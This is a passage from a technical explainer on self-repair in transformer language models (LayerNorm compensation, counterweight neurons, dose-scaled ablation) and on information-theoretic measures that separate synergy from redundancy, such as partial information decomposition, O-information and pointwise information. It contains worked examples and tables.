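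Part of the effect came from a component that does not respond to the missing head at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, a normalisation step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its overall size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the factor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains gets larger. For a head with only this step after it,

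$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

A small change in $S$ is enough to produce apparent self-repair. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.02\times 15 - 1.02\times 0.5 = -0.21$, and the formula gives 0.29 of self-repair, although no other component has changed its output.

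On the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M mattered most, the ratio exceeded 1 in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers, LayerNorm made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that behave like the counterweight in the table, an effect they call anti-erasure. These neurons partly cancel a head's contribution in the intact model and cancel less of it once the head is removed. A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, in a layer of 11,008 neurons. But the neurons involved change with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M,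 no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in each direction, and their effects largely cancelled out.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism. They also offered the iterative inference hypothesis as a speculative reason to expect real standby heads. Under this hypothesis, each layer reduces the remaining error in a running guess at the next word. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest one to detect that the job is needed does it and leaves a signal that it is done. If a researcher ablates that head, a later head does the job instead.

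This hypothesis covers at most some heads. When the researchers fed one head in GPT-2 Medium three times its own output, the head contributed less, which fits the hypothesis. But heads that do basic jobs, such as copying information from the previous token, did not seem to be repaired.

### Ablation as a dose

These earlier studies established that compensation happens, but they measured it by deletion, which compares a network with only one altered version of itself. That comparison cannot show whether a unit switches on when another fails or was responding to it in proportion all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the strength of the disturbance. They argue that much of what looks like self-repair is the release of opposition that was there before the ablation.

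They asked four language models whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact, and they kept only pairs that the model judged correctly. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the correct verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one. They studied directions, most of which were single MLP neurons. Each direction has a fixed effect on the residual stream and an activation that varies with the input.

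In each model, they identified one or two "core" neurons that supported the correct verdict on both true and false statements. Swapping these neurons' activations for their values on the partner statement removed more than half of the margin:

| Model | Core neurons | Margin, intact | Margin, core swapped | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
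| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

(The margins are sums over the true and the false statement of a pair.)

The swap is one point on a scale. Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. With the midpoint $m=\tfrac12(a(x)+a(x'))$ and the contrast $\Delta=a(x')-a(x)$, any value $v$ that a researcher might insert corresponds to a dose

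$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of $+1$ leaves the neuron unchanged, $0$ sets it to the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, and $-1$ is the full swap.

On this scale, the dose from an ordinary ablation depends on the data. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of $-2$, well past a full swap. It gives the false statement a dose of $+2$, which strengthens the original signal because the neuron moves from 1 to 0, further from its value of 3 on the true statement.

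Mean ablation is neutral on average if the dataset is balanced, but not for every pair. If the activations in a pair are 2.1 and 1.9 and the dataset mean is 2.2, the doses are $+2$ and $-2$. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. Resample ablation changes little if the replacement comes from a statement of the same class, but is nearly a full swap if it comes from the opposite class. If other units respond in proportion to the dose, uneven doses would explain some of the variation between tokens that looked like noise in earlier work, but the researchers did not test this prediction on the earlier data.

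To measure how another direction $r$ responds, they nest one intervention inside another. They first fix the core at a chosen dose, with the mirror-image value on the partner statement. With the core fixed, they record the activation of $r$ on the partner statement, insert it into the run on the original statement, and measure how far the margin falls. This fall, $E_r(\lambda)$, is the contribution of $r$ at that dose, positive if $r$ supports the correct verdict and negative if $r$ opposes it. It is a total effect because it includes any reaction by later layers, so unlike a direct effect, it can reveal what units do in earlier layers.

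Between a dose of $+1$ and a dose of $-1$, the contribution is close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes when the core is neutral. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly $r$ passes on the core's signal, and in which direction. Ahmad and colleagues call $r$ a relay if the slope is positive and a counterweight if it is negative. A standby with a threshold would instead give a curve that is flat at first and rises once the core's signal has fallen far enough.

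### One neuron in Mistral

Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral raises the logits of words such as "false". Its fitted slope is $-0.399$, with an intercept of $-0.404$ on true statements and $-0.382$ on false ones.

| Dose of the core | Line, true statements | Measured | Line, false statements | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ (intact) | −0.80 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.75 |
| $-1$ (full swap) | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
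| $-3$ | +0.79 | +1.09 | +0.81 | +1.24 |
| $-5$ | +1.59 | +1.49 | +1.61 | +1.75 |
| $-7$ | +2.39 | +1.44 | +2.41 | +1.73 |

In the intact model, this neuron lowers the correct verdict's margin by about 0.77. About half of that reduction comes from the core and the rest from other sources, since the line still gives about $-0.4$ at a dose of 0. At a full swap, the neuron contributes almost nothing. Its contribution rises by 0.8 because it no longer lowers the margin, but a researcher who compared only the intact and swapped models might conclude that it was compensating for the swap.

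Beyond a full swap, the core pushes hard towards the wrong verdict. The neuron opposes the core, so it now actively supports the correct verdict, which makes it look even more like a backup. In this range the measurements also depart from the line, first rising above it and then levelling off.

The researchers fitted the line to doses of $+1$, 0 and $-1$, then measured the response at $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The measured responses differed from the line by at most 2.1% of the neuron's range of responses. This was one of the best-fitting directions in Mistral, so a typical direction would follow the law less closely.

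### How well the law holds

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. According to the paper's abstract, the 68 follow the linear law, but the test behind that count concerned only the slope, so a direction with a clearly curved response could also pass.

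The half-dose results support the straight line. Lines fitted without these results predicted them with a median error of 9% of a direction's range and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Much of this accuracy depended on giving true and false statements separate intercepts. With a single intercept, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each direction's average.

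The half doses also lie between doses used in the fit, so any smooth curve should predict them well. A slightly curved line predicted them better than a straight one. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the response is smooth and roughly linear. The result is still useful evidence, because a sharp switch would have produced large errors.

Two further results suggest that the coupling exists before any ablation. First, the similarity between what a core neuron writes and what a later direction reads, computed from the weights alone, predicted how the directions ranked by size of slope (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). It did not predict whether they were counterweights or relays. Second, the same kind of response appeared in versions of the four models without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning did not create it.

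LayerNorm accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons the researchers checked. This is consistent with the earlier figure of about 30%, because deleting a signal shrinks the residual stream, while replacing it with another signal does not necessarily do so.

The researchers then returned to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, with two name movers in layer 9 as the core. Ten heads of the published circuit lie in later layers, where the intervention can affect them. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, including five of the backup name movers. The copy suppression head had the steepest slope, $-0.886$, seven times the next largest. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers controlled the copy suppression head along with the core.

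### What remains of the spare copies

If ablating one unit has little effect and another unit's contribution rises, that is not good evidence that the network has a spare unit, although it is often taken as such. Counterweights produce the same pattern, and the 2026 experiments found many of them.

The paper goes further and describes the backup heads' behaviour as the release of a coupling that was already active. The negative slopes support that, but they do not show that the heads oppose the right name. A negative slope means only that a unit contributes more as the core contributes less. A unit with a negative slope and a large enough positive intercept helps in the intact model and helps more when the core fails.

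Some of the directions called counterweights are of this kind. One direction in an attention head of Mistral's layer 22 has an intercept of $+0.302$ and a slope of $-0.083$. Its fitted contribution rises from 0.22 in the intact model to 0.39 at a full swap. It is in practice a partial backup, although it has no threshold and is already active before any failure. One of the seven heads in GPT-2 Small is itself a name mover in the original study's classification, so it is odd to describe its role as simple opposition. The evidence against heads that switch on only after damage is therefore stronger than the evidence against backup in general.

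Ahmad and colleagues state that their results also do not exclude true standbys, units with almost no coupling in the intact model that become active only under ablation. They say such a unit would fall outside their account. Simultaneous copies also remain possible. In the models with two core neurons, disturbing both at a low dose changed the other directions by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each alone. The researchers attribute the excess to the signal that the untouched neuron still carries when only one is disturbed, as expected if the two neurons partly duplicate each other.

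The scope is also narrow. Apart from the test on GPT-2 Small, all the results come from one true-or-false task, with the answer read at a single token. The researchers chose directions whose output raises or lowers words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong". In Qwen alone, 6,310 directions met that description, but they tested only 97 across all four models. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore weak evidence about networks as a whole. The linear law holds only for doses between $+1$ and $-1$, roughly the range of values that the core neurons take on real statements, and zero ablation often falls outside that range.

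If counterweights are common, they also create a problem for steering, in which researchers push a model's activations along a direction found with a probe. A counterweight would score well as a truth feature in probing, but strengthening it would push the verdict the wrong way. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

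## Measures that separate synergy from redundancy

The most direct way to test whether two units hold information in combination is to take what they carry together and subtract what each carries alone. For units $A$ and $B$ and a target $Y$, the result is the whole-minus-sum score:

$$\text{WMS} = I(A,B;Y) - I(A;Y) - I(B;Y).$$

The score is positive when the pair has more synergy than redundancy and negative when it has less. XOR scores $1-0-0=+1$ bit, and two exact copies of a fair bit score $1-1-1=-1$ bit. "A but not B" scores $+0.19$ bits, and a property that two features each copy with noise scores $-0.10$ bits.

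Researchers have used this quantity for decades under names such as interaction information and co-information, sometimes with the sign reversed. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) points out that they traditionally used it to measure synergy and redundancy together. Its main defect is that the two can cancel.

### A score of zero with one bit of each

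Suppose $c$, $u$ and $v$ are independent fair bits. Unit $A$ holds $c$ and $u$, and unit $B$ holds $c$ and $v$. (A unit with four states could be an attention head or a small group of neurons.) The target consists of $c$ and the XOR of $u$ and $v$. Both units carry $c$, which gives one bit of redundancy, and the XOR gives one bit of synergy. Each unit carries 1 bit about the target and the pair carries 2, so the score is $2-1-1=0$. Two units that carry no information about the target would also score 0.

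*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) uses this example to show that averaging does not cause the cancellation. The target has four equally likely values. Any state of $A$ rules out two of them, giving 1 bit, and so does any state of $B$. Together, $A$ and $B$ rule out three, giving 2 bits. Each of the eight possible activity patterns therefore scores $2-1-1=0$ by itself. Every pattern is both synergistic and redundant, so examining patterns one at a time does not help here, as it can when some patterns are synergistic and others redundant.

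With more than two units, the score also counts redundancy repeatedly. A bit that four units all hold adds 1 to the joint information and 4 to the sum, so it lowers the score by 3 and can cancel three bits of synergy. Griffith and Koch conclude that the score can only underestimate synergy, and that the gap can widen with more units.

### Four terms and three equations

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed to measure synergy and redundancy separately. Their partial information decomposition splits what two units carry about a target into four terms: redundancy $R$, the unique information $U_A$ and $U_B$ of each unit, and synergy $S$. The terms must add up to the ordinary mutual informations:

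$$
\begin{aligned}
I(A;Y) &= R + U_A,\\
I(B;Y) &= R + U_B,\\
I(A,B;Y) &= R + U_A + U_B + S.
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives $\text{WMS}=S-R$, so equal amounts of synergy and redundancy cancel in the score. Three equations are not enough to determine the four unknowns, but defining one of them, usually redundancy, determines the other three.

An example from neuroscience shows how much depends on that definition. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, imagine two visual neurons that each respond to a bar in a different part of a screen. The screen shows nothing, a short bar in the first place, a short bar in the second, or a long bar that covers both, all equally often. The target is the stimulus, which has 2 bits of entropy. It is in effect a pair of independent bits, and each neuron carries one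 of them. Intuitively, each neuron provides 1 bit of unique information, and there is no redundancy or synergy.

Yet the three mutual informations are 1, 1 and 2 bits, as in the example with $c$, $u$ and $v$. In both cases, the equations allow any $R$ between 0 and 1, with $S=R$ and $U_A=U_B=1-R$. No formula that uses only those three numbers can distinguish the two cases.

### The minimum rule

The most common definition is such a formula. It sets redundancy equal to the information that the less informative unit carries:

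$$R = \min\{I(A;Y),\, I(B;Y)\}.$$

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes this minimum-mutual-information rule as canonical for Gaussian variables but says it may be unsuitable for others. For the units with a shared bit $c$, the rule gives the expected 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. It gives the same result for the two neurons that respond to different places, although they have nothing in common.

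This follows from how the rule works. It always leaves the less informative unit with no unique information, so it can never find that both units contribute something of their own. Substituting the rule into the equations gives

$$S = I(A,B;Y) - \max\{I(A;Y),\, I(B;Y)\}.$$

Under the minimum rule, synergy is how much more information a pair of units carries about a property than the better unit carries alone. Positive synergy is weak evidence of a compound feature, as is a layer predicting a property better than its best neuron does.

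Williams and Beer's own measure computes how much information each unit gives about each value of the target, takes the smaller amount for each value, and then averages these minimums. One of their examples is equivalent to an image classifier with three equally common classes, cat, dog and neither, where $A$ is active only for cats and $B$ only for dogs. Each unit carries 0.92 bits, and the minimum rule would count all of it as redundant. Because $A$ is most informative about cats and $B$ about dogs, Williams and Beer's measure gives only 0.58 bits of redundancy, with 0.33 bits of unique information for each unit and 0.33 bits of synergy. The redundancy corresponds to the information from a silent unit, which rules out one of the three classes.

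But for the two neurons, their measure fails in the same way as the minimum rule. Each neuron provides 1 bit about each of the four stimuli, so the smaller amount is always 1 bit. Griffith and Koch draw the equivalent case as a circuit whose wires never touch and call the result "palpably strange". Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) also found the measure unsatisfactory and proposed a replacement for two units in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*. They required what is now known as the identity axiom, which says that when the target is the joint state of $A$ and $B$, the redundancy must equal the mutual information between $A$ and $B$, which is zero if they are independent.

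### A definition that passes the test

Griffith and Koch, and independently Bertschinger and colleagues in 2014, found a definition that handles both cases. It compares the real network with an imaginary one in which each unit has the same relationship to the target but the units may relate to each other differently. Among all such imaginary networks, the analyst finds the one whose pair carries the least information about the target. Whatever the real pair carries beyond that minimum must come from how the units combine, so it counts as synergy:

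$$S = I(A,B;Y) - \min_{Q} I_Q(A,B;Y).$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all joint distributions with the real relationship between $A$ and $Y$ and the real relationship between $B$ and $Y$.

In the two-neuron example, each stimulus determines the state of both neurons, which leaves nothing to vary, so the minimum equals the real value of 2 bits and synergy is zero. In the example with $c$, $u$ and $v$, the target determines whether $u$ and $v$ match but not their individual values. An imaginary network can therefore have independent $u$ and $v$ without changing either unit's relationship to the target. The pair in that network carries only $c$, so the minimum is 1 bit and the other bit is synergy.

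The table applies both definitions to the examples so far, in bits. The unique information is the same for both units in every row.

| Target | Score | Minimum rule: $R$, $U$, $S$ | Bertschinger: $R$, $U$, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | +1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Bit with two exact copies | −1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| "A but not B" | +0.19 | 0.31, 0, 0.50 | 0.31, 0, 0.50 |
| Property behind two noisy copies | −0.10 | 0.28, 0, 0.18 | 0.28, 0, 0.18 |
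| Shared bit plus an XOR | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Two bars in different places | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

Even under the better definition, the two noisy copies have 0.18 bits of synergy, although they contain no hidden XOR. An observer who sees both copies can be more confident when they agree, and this improvement over one copy counts as synergy because neither unit provides it alone. A positive synergy term therefore does not establish that units encode a property through their combination, as they do in XOR. Comparing synergy with redundancy helps distinguish the two cases, because redundancy is larger than synergy for the noisy copies and zero for XOR.

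The property "A but not B" has redundancy even though $a$ and $b$ are independent. The property is absent if $a$ is silent or $b$ is active, so each unit can provide some of the same evidence. Researchers call this mechanistic redundancy because it comes from how the property depends on the units, unlike source redundancy, which comes from correlation between the units.

### How far the definitions disagree

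*Translating Measures onto Mechanisms* (Rebbin, Down and colleagues, 2025) compares seven definitions on an AND gate, which is "A but not B" with the second unit's states relabelled. Four of them, including the minimum rule and that of Bertschinger and colleagues, give 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 of synergy. The other three give redundancies of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.56, with synergies of 0.29, 0.31 and 0.75. The definition with the highest values also assigns each unit $-0.25$ bits of unique information. Synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.19 bits under all seven, because the difference is the whole-minus-sum score, which does not depend on the definition.

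The amounts of redundancy and synergy also depend on the choice of target. If the target is one of the gate's inputs and the gate's output is one of the units, the first four definitions give no redundancy and 0.19 bits of synergy. In a network, the amounts can therefore depend on whether the target is a property of the input or the network's own output.

Although the definitions disagree, ordinary mutual information limits how far they can do so. If none of the four terms is negative, redundancy cannot exceed what either unit carries, and synergy must lie in the range

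$$\max\{0,\text{WMS}\} \;\le\; S \;\le\; I(A,B;Y)-\max\{I(A;Y),I(B;Y)\}.$$

The minimum rule gives the upper limit. For "A but not B", the range is 0.19 to 0.50 bits, and Griffith and Koch use the same two limits for the AND gate. For the two neurons, the range is 0 to 1 bit, which is too wide to help. For XOR, both limits are 1 bit, so every definition without negative terms must give that value. The range is never wider than the information the less informative unit carries, so claims of synergy are safest when at least one unit carries almost no information alone. This is also when testing units one at a time is most likely to miss the information.

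### More than two units

With three units, a term can mix redundancy and synergy. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 hold independent bits and neuron 3, in the next layer, holds their XOR. An observer can get the XOR from neuron 3 alone or from neurons 1 and 2 together. Williams and Beer write this term as $\{3\}\{12\}$. In Griffith and Koch's terms, the set of three neurons has no synergy about the XOR, because neuron 3 alone carries all the information about it. Without neuron 3, the set has one full bit of synergy, so an analyst who pools neurons from several layers can miss a compound feature.

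To calculate the terms, an analyst uses a redundancy function to measure what all the alternatives in a list have in common, then subtracts the terms for simpler lists. The number of terms grows extremely fast:

| Units | Terms |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 166 |
| 5 | 7,579 |

A partial information decomposition for six units would need nearly eight million terms. Its lattice defines how the terms are related but does not determine their values, as Finn and Lizier (2018) explain in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, which develops a version for single outcomes.

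No redundancy function can give those values every property researchers want. Williams and Beer required that redundancy not depend on the order of the units, that a single unit's redundancy with itself equal its mutual information with the target, and that adding another unit never increase the redundancy. In *Reconsidering unique information*, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved that no decomposition can satisfy these axioms and the identity axiom while keeping every term non-negative.

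Three neurons like those above are enough to show the conflict. Let the target be their joint state, which has 2 bits of entropy because any two of them determine the third. Neuron 1 and the pair of neurons 2 and 3 have 1 bit in common, so the identity axiom sets their redundancy at 1 bit. Any two single neurons are independent, so the simpler lists contribute nothing and the term $\{1\}\{23\}$ is the full 1 bit. The terms $\{2\}\{13\}$ and $\{3\}\{12\}$ are also 1 bit each, by the same reasoning. These three terms add up to 3 bits, but the neurons carry only 2, so some other term must be negative.

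Researchers have responded by giving up different requirements. The definition of Bertschinger and colleagues satisfies all of them for two units, but it can't be extended to three without violating at least one. Another proposal counts information as redundant only if the units share it exactly. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (Banerjee, 2014) shows that this measure gives zero for most distributions of interest. Two identical bits have 1 bit in common, but if they differ even once in a million cases, the measured redundancy drops to zero, so the measure is unsuitable for noisy activations.

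New definitions continue to appear. *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation* (Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano, 2026) starts from two simplified models of the data. In one, $B$ adds nothing about the target beyond $A$, and in the other, $A$ adds nothing beyond $B$. The paper defines synergy as the distance between the real distribution and the nearest blend of the two models. A blend reproduces the two neurons exactly, so their synergy is zero, while the nearest blend to the XOR of $u$ and $v$ is 1 bit away, so its synergy is 1 bit. This definition therefore passes both tests too. Rebbin and colleagues report that researchers have largely given up on agreeing on a single redundancy function and now accept several.

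### Summaries for many units

For large groups of units, researchers often calculate a single balance between redundancy and synergy. The O-information does this for a set of variables without singling out a target. It is the difference between two measures of how strongly the variables depend on each other:

$$\Omega = \underbrace{\sum_i H(X_i) - H(X)}_{\text{total correlation}} \;-\; \underbrace{\Big(H(X)-\sum_i H(X_i\mid X_{-i})\Big)}_{\text{dual total correlation}},$$

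where $X$ is the joint state of all the variables and $X_{-i}$ is that of all except $X_i$. Total correlation is higher for copies, and dual total correlation is higher for XOR.

| Three variables | Joint entropy | Total correlation | Dual total correlation | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fair bits and their XOR | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Three copies of a fair bit | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |

A negative O-information means that synergy dominates. The measure does not depend on a disputed definition, and Rebbin and colleagues note that measures of this type can handle hundreds of variables. But for three variables, it equals the whole-minus-sum score with the opposite sign, whichever variable is the target, so equal amounts of synergy and redundancy still cancel. It is 0 both for the units with a shared bit and an XOR and for the two neurons.

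Rebbin and colleagues suggest also reporting the sum of the two correlations, which measures the overall strength of dependence. The sum is 6 bits for the units with a shared bit and 4 bits for the two neurons. It is 0 for independent variables, so it distinguishes both cases from independence, but it does not show whether synergy is present.

O-information is also limited for interpretability because it has no target variable. A negative value for a layer's neurons could mean that one neuron computes the XOR of two others, and it doesn't show whether the group encodes any particular property of the input. An analyst can include the property as one of the variables, but dependence among the neurons still contributes to the total.

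Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon invariants*, kept the target and looked for properties of the decomposition that every definition must agree on. One is the average degree of redundancy, which is the number of single units from which an observer could get a given piece of information, averaged over all the information the units carry. Another is the average degree of vulnerability, which is the number of units that the observer could not do without. For $n$ units, they are

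$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_{i} I(X_i;Y)}{I(X;Y)}, \qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_{i} I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i})}{I(X;Y)}.$$

The first formula works because its sum counts a bit three times if three units each carry it, and doesn't count a synergistic bit at all. The second counts only what each unit adds to all the others, so it counts a bit once for every unit needed to recover it.

For two units, the second measure adds nothing, since $\bar v = 2-\bar r$. With three units, the two measures can separate arrangements that a search for single informative units would treat alike:

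| Arrangement of three units | $\bar r$ | $\bar v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the target | 3 | 0 |
| Two units whose XOR is the target, and an idle unit | 0 | 2 |
| The same XOR, with the third unit a copy of one input | 0 | 1 |
| A code in which any two units determine the target and none alone gives a hint | 0 | 0 |

An example of the last arrangement is a target $s$ with the values 0, 1 and 2, a random number $k$ with the same range, and three units that hold $s+k$, $s+2k$ and $k$, each modulo 3. Probing any unit alone would find nothing. Any two units determine $s$, so single-unit ablation could miss the feature too, if the network can read $s$ from whichever two remain.

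Both invariants are averages, so synergy and redundancy can still offset each other within them. The units with a shared bit have $\bar r = 1$, halfway between the value for a bit that both units carry and the value for a bit that neither carries alone. The two neurons also have $\bar r = 1$, because each of their bits belongs to exactly one neuron.

### Following information over time

Integrated information decomposition extends the method to systems that change over time. It treats the states of two units at one moment as sources and their states at a later moment as targets. Information can be redundant, unique to either unit or synergistic at each of the two times, which gives $4\times4=16$ terms. If both units store the same bit at both times, that bit stays redundant. If each unit's next state is the XOR of the two current states, synergistic information becomes redundant. Liardi and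 colleagues also describe erasure, in which information that both units held survives in only one. The mutual informations between the units' earlier and later states give nine equations for the 16 terms, so the analyst must supply seven more from a definition of redundancy. In a language model, the time steps can be successive tokens. Because the target is the units' own later activity, synergy in this sense is not evidence that the units encode a property of the input.

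### Whether claims about AI need a decomposition

Riedl and Rosas argue that AI researchers should base claims of synergy and emergence on information decomposition. In current work, "synergy" can refer to interactions between attention heads, circuits spread over several layers, superposition, or a group of AI agents outperforming its members. Without a common criterion, they say, researchers can't compare these claims or properly dispute them. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task. Where calculating every term of the decomposition is impractical, they recommend analysing small subsets of units or using summaries such as the O-information, with the decomposition as a guide to what each number measures.

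The argument for a shared vocabulary is strong, because the whole-minus-sum score and the O-information conflate different quantities. But the criterion for synergy is only as precise as the chosen definition of redundancy. The minimum rule makes it very easy to meet, because synergy is then positive whenever a pair of units carries more information than either unit alone. The two neurons meet it even though each works entirely independently.

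The problem also affects one of the paper's own tests for emergence, which checks whether the present states of two components carry synergistic information about their joint future state. If two unrelated units each store a random bit and never change it, each carries 1 bit about the joint future and the pair carries 2. These are the same values as for the two neurons, so the minimum rule would give 1 bit of synergy.

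The paper cites an experiment that applied this test to groups of language-model agents and checked the result with two definitions of redundancy, the minimum rule and Williams and Beer's measure. Both definitions are wrong in the same way here, so their agreement does little to support the result. The experiment also compared its scores with several baselines, including one for agents whose behaviour simply persists over time, so the result is not necessarily an artefact.

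Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that some requirements for a definition are incompatible and conclude that researchers must choose a definition to suit their problem. They add that the choice of parts, target and timescale limits any claim, and recommend testing whether a result holds under other choices. In practice, many definitions have given similar results. Rebbin and colleagues report strong correlations between several of them on neuroscience data, but warn that conclusions still depend on the assumptions behind the definition. Two correlated definitions rank pairs of units similarly, but they may still disagree on how much synergy a pair has, or whether it has any.

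Some claims of synergy do not depend on which definition of redundancy is used. In a study of people working with an AI system, Riedl and Rosas focus on questions that were hard for the person and that the AI could not solve alone. Neither source alone carries much information about success, so no definition could count much as redundant. Likewise, if two neurons each carry almost no information about a property but together predict it well, the pair has synergy under any definition without negative terms. If both neurons are informative alone, researchers should report the decomposition along with the mutual information between the property and each neuron, and between the property and the pair, so that readers can work out the range of possible synergy values.

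## The information carried by one activity pattern

Mutual information and the terms of its decomposition are averages over activity patterns. If two units carry 0.81 bits about a property, every pattern might provide 0.81 bits, or one rare pattern might provide 2 bits while the rest provide much less. Neuroscientists developed measures for single patterns because an animal must react to the pattern its neurons are producing at that moment. The same measures work for any units whose joint states an analyst can count.

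### Pointwise and specific information

Let $r$ be an activity pattern and $y$ a value of the target. The pointwise information between them is

$$i(r;y)=\log_2\frac{p(y\mid r)}{p(y)}.$$

The information is positive if the pattern makes the value $y$ more likely and negative if it makes $y$ less likely. In the linked-coins example, it was 0.68 bits when the unit's state matched the target and $-1.32$ bits when it did not.

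Pointwise information depends on which value the target really has. To find what a pattern says about the target as a whole, an analyst averages over the target's values, weighting each by its probability given the pattern. The result is the pattern's specific information:

$$I(r;Y)=\sum_y p(y\mid r)\log_2\frac{p(y\mid r)}{p(y)}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p(y\mid r)$ from $p(y)$, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the pattern leaves the probabilities of $y$ unchanged.

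DeWeese and Meister (1999) proposed an alternative in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*. They measure how far the pattern lowers the uncertainty about the target:

$$H(Y)-H(Y\mid r).$$

(The names are confusing. The reference entry *State-dependent information* uses "specific information" for this drop in entropy, not for the divergence.)

The property "A but not B" shows how the two measures differ. The target is 1 when $a=1$ and $b=0$, which happens on a quarter of inputs.

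| Observed state | Chance that the target is 1 | Specific information | Drop in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1,\ b=0$ | 100% | 2.00 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Any other joint pattern | 0% | 0.42 bits | 0.81 bits |
| $a=1$ alone | 50% | 0.21 bits | −0.19 bits |
| $a=0$ alone | 0% | 0.42 bits | 0.81 bits |

All four joint patterns are equally informative when measured by the drop in entropy, because each one determines the target. Specific information is higher for the first pattern because it shows that the target is 1 when 0 was more likely. The measures also disagree about $a=1$ alone. It is relevant evidence because it raises the chance that the target is 1 from 25% to 50%, but it leaves the observer less certain, so the drop in entropy is negative.

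The drop in entropy has the advantage of adding up over successive observations. Learning $a=1$ gives $-0.19$ bits, and then learning $b=0$ gives another 1 bit, for a total of 0.81 bits. The divergences for the same two steps are 0.21 bits and 1 bit, which do not add up to the 2 bits for both observations together. If all values of the target are equally common, the two measures agree for every pattern.

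They also have the same average over patterns. For specific information,

$$\sum_r p(r)\sum_y p(y\mid r)\log_2\frac{p(y\mid r)}{p(y)}=\sum_{r,y}p(r,y)\log_2\frac{p(y\mid r)}{p(y)}=I(R;Y),$$

which is also the average of the pointwise information over all pairs of pattern and target. For the drop in entropy, the average is $H(Y)-H(Y\mid R)$, which is again the mutual information. In the table, $\tfrac14\times 2+\tfrac34\times 0.415$ gives the 0.81 bits that the pair carries. The three measures divide the same total among the patterns in different ways.

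### Measuring an event by its timing

These formulas require a target with known values. Someone recording from a neuron often doesn't have those values, because nobody knows which property of the stimulus the neuron responds to. *Synergy in a Neural Code* (Brenner, Strong and colleagues, 2000; preprinted in 1999 as *Symbols and synergy in a neural code*) describes a method that works without them. It measures the information in any event that an observer can recognise in a recording, such as a single spike (the brief electrical pulse that a neuron fires), two spikes 3 milliseconds apart, or simultaneous spikes from two cells.

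The experimenter shows an animal the same film of length $T$ many times and counts how often the event $E$ occurs at each moment. This gives an event rate $r_E(t)$ with an average of $\bar r_E$. An observer who knows nothing about the film would consider every moment equally likely for the event, so the probability density is $1/T$ and the entropy is $\log_2 T$. Once the film is known, the event is more likely where its rate is high, and the density becomes $r_E(t)/(T\bar r_E)$. The information is the difference between the two entropies:

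$$I(E;s)=\log_2 T+\int_0^T \frac{r_E(t)}{T\bar r_E}\log_2\frac{r_E(t)}{T\bar r_E}\,dt=\frac1T\int_0^T\frac{r_E(t)}{\bar r_E}\log_2\frac{r_E(t)}{\bar r_E}\,dt.$$

An event that occurs at a constant rate throughout the film carries no information. If an event occurs at a constant rate during one quarter of the film and never outside it, the ratio $r_E/\bar r_E$ is 4 in that quarter, and the event carries $\tfrac14\times4\times\log_2 4=2$ bits.

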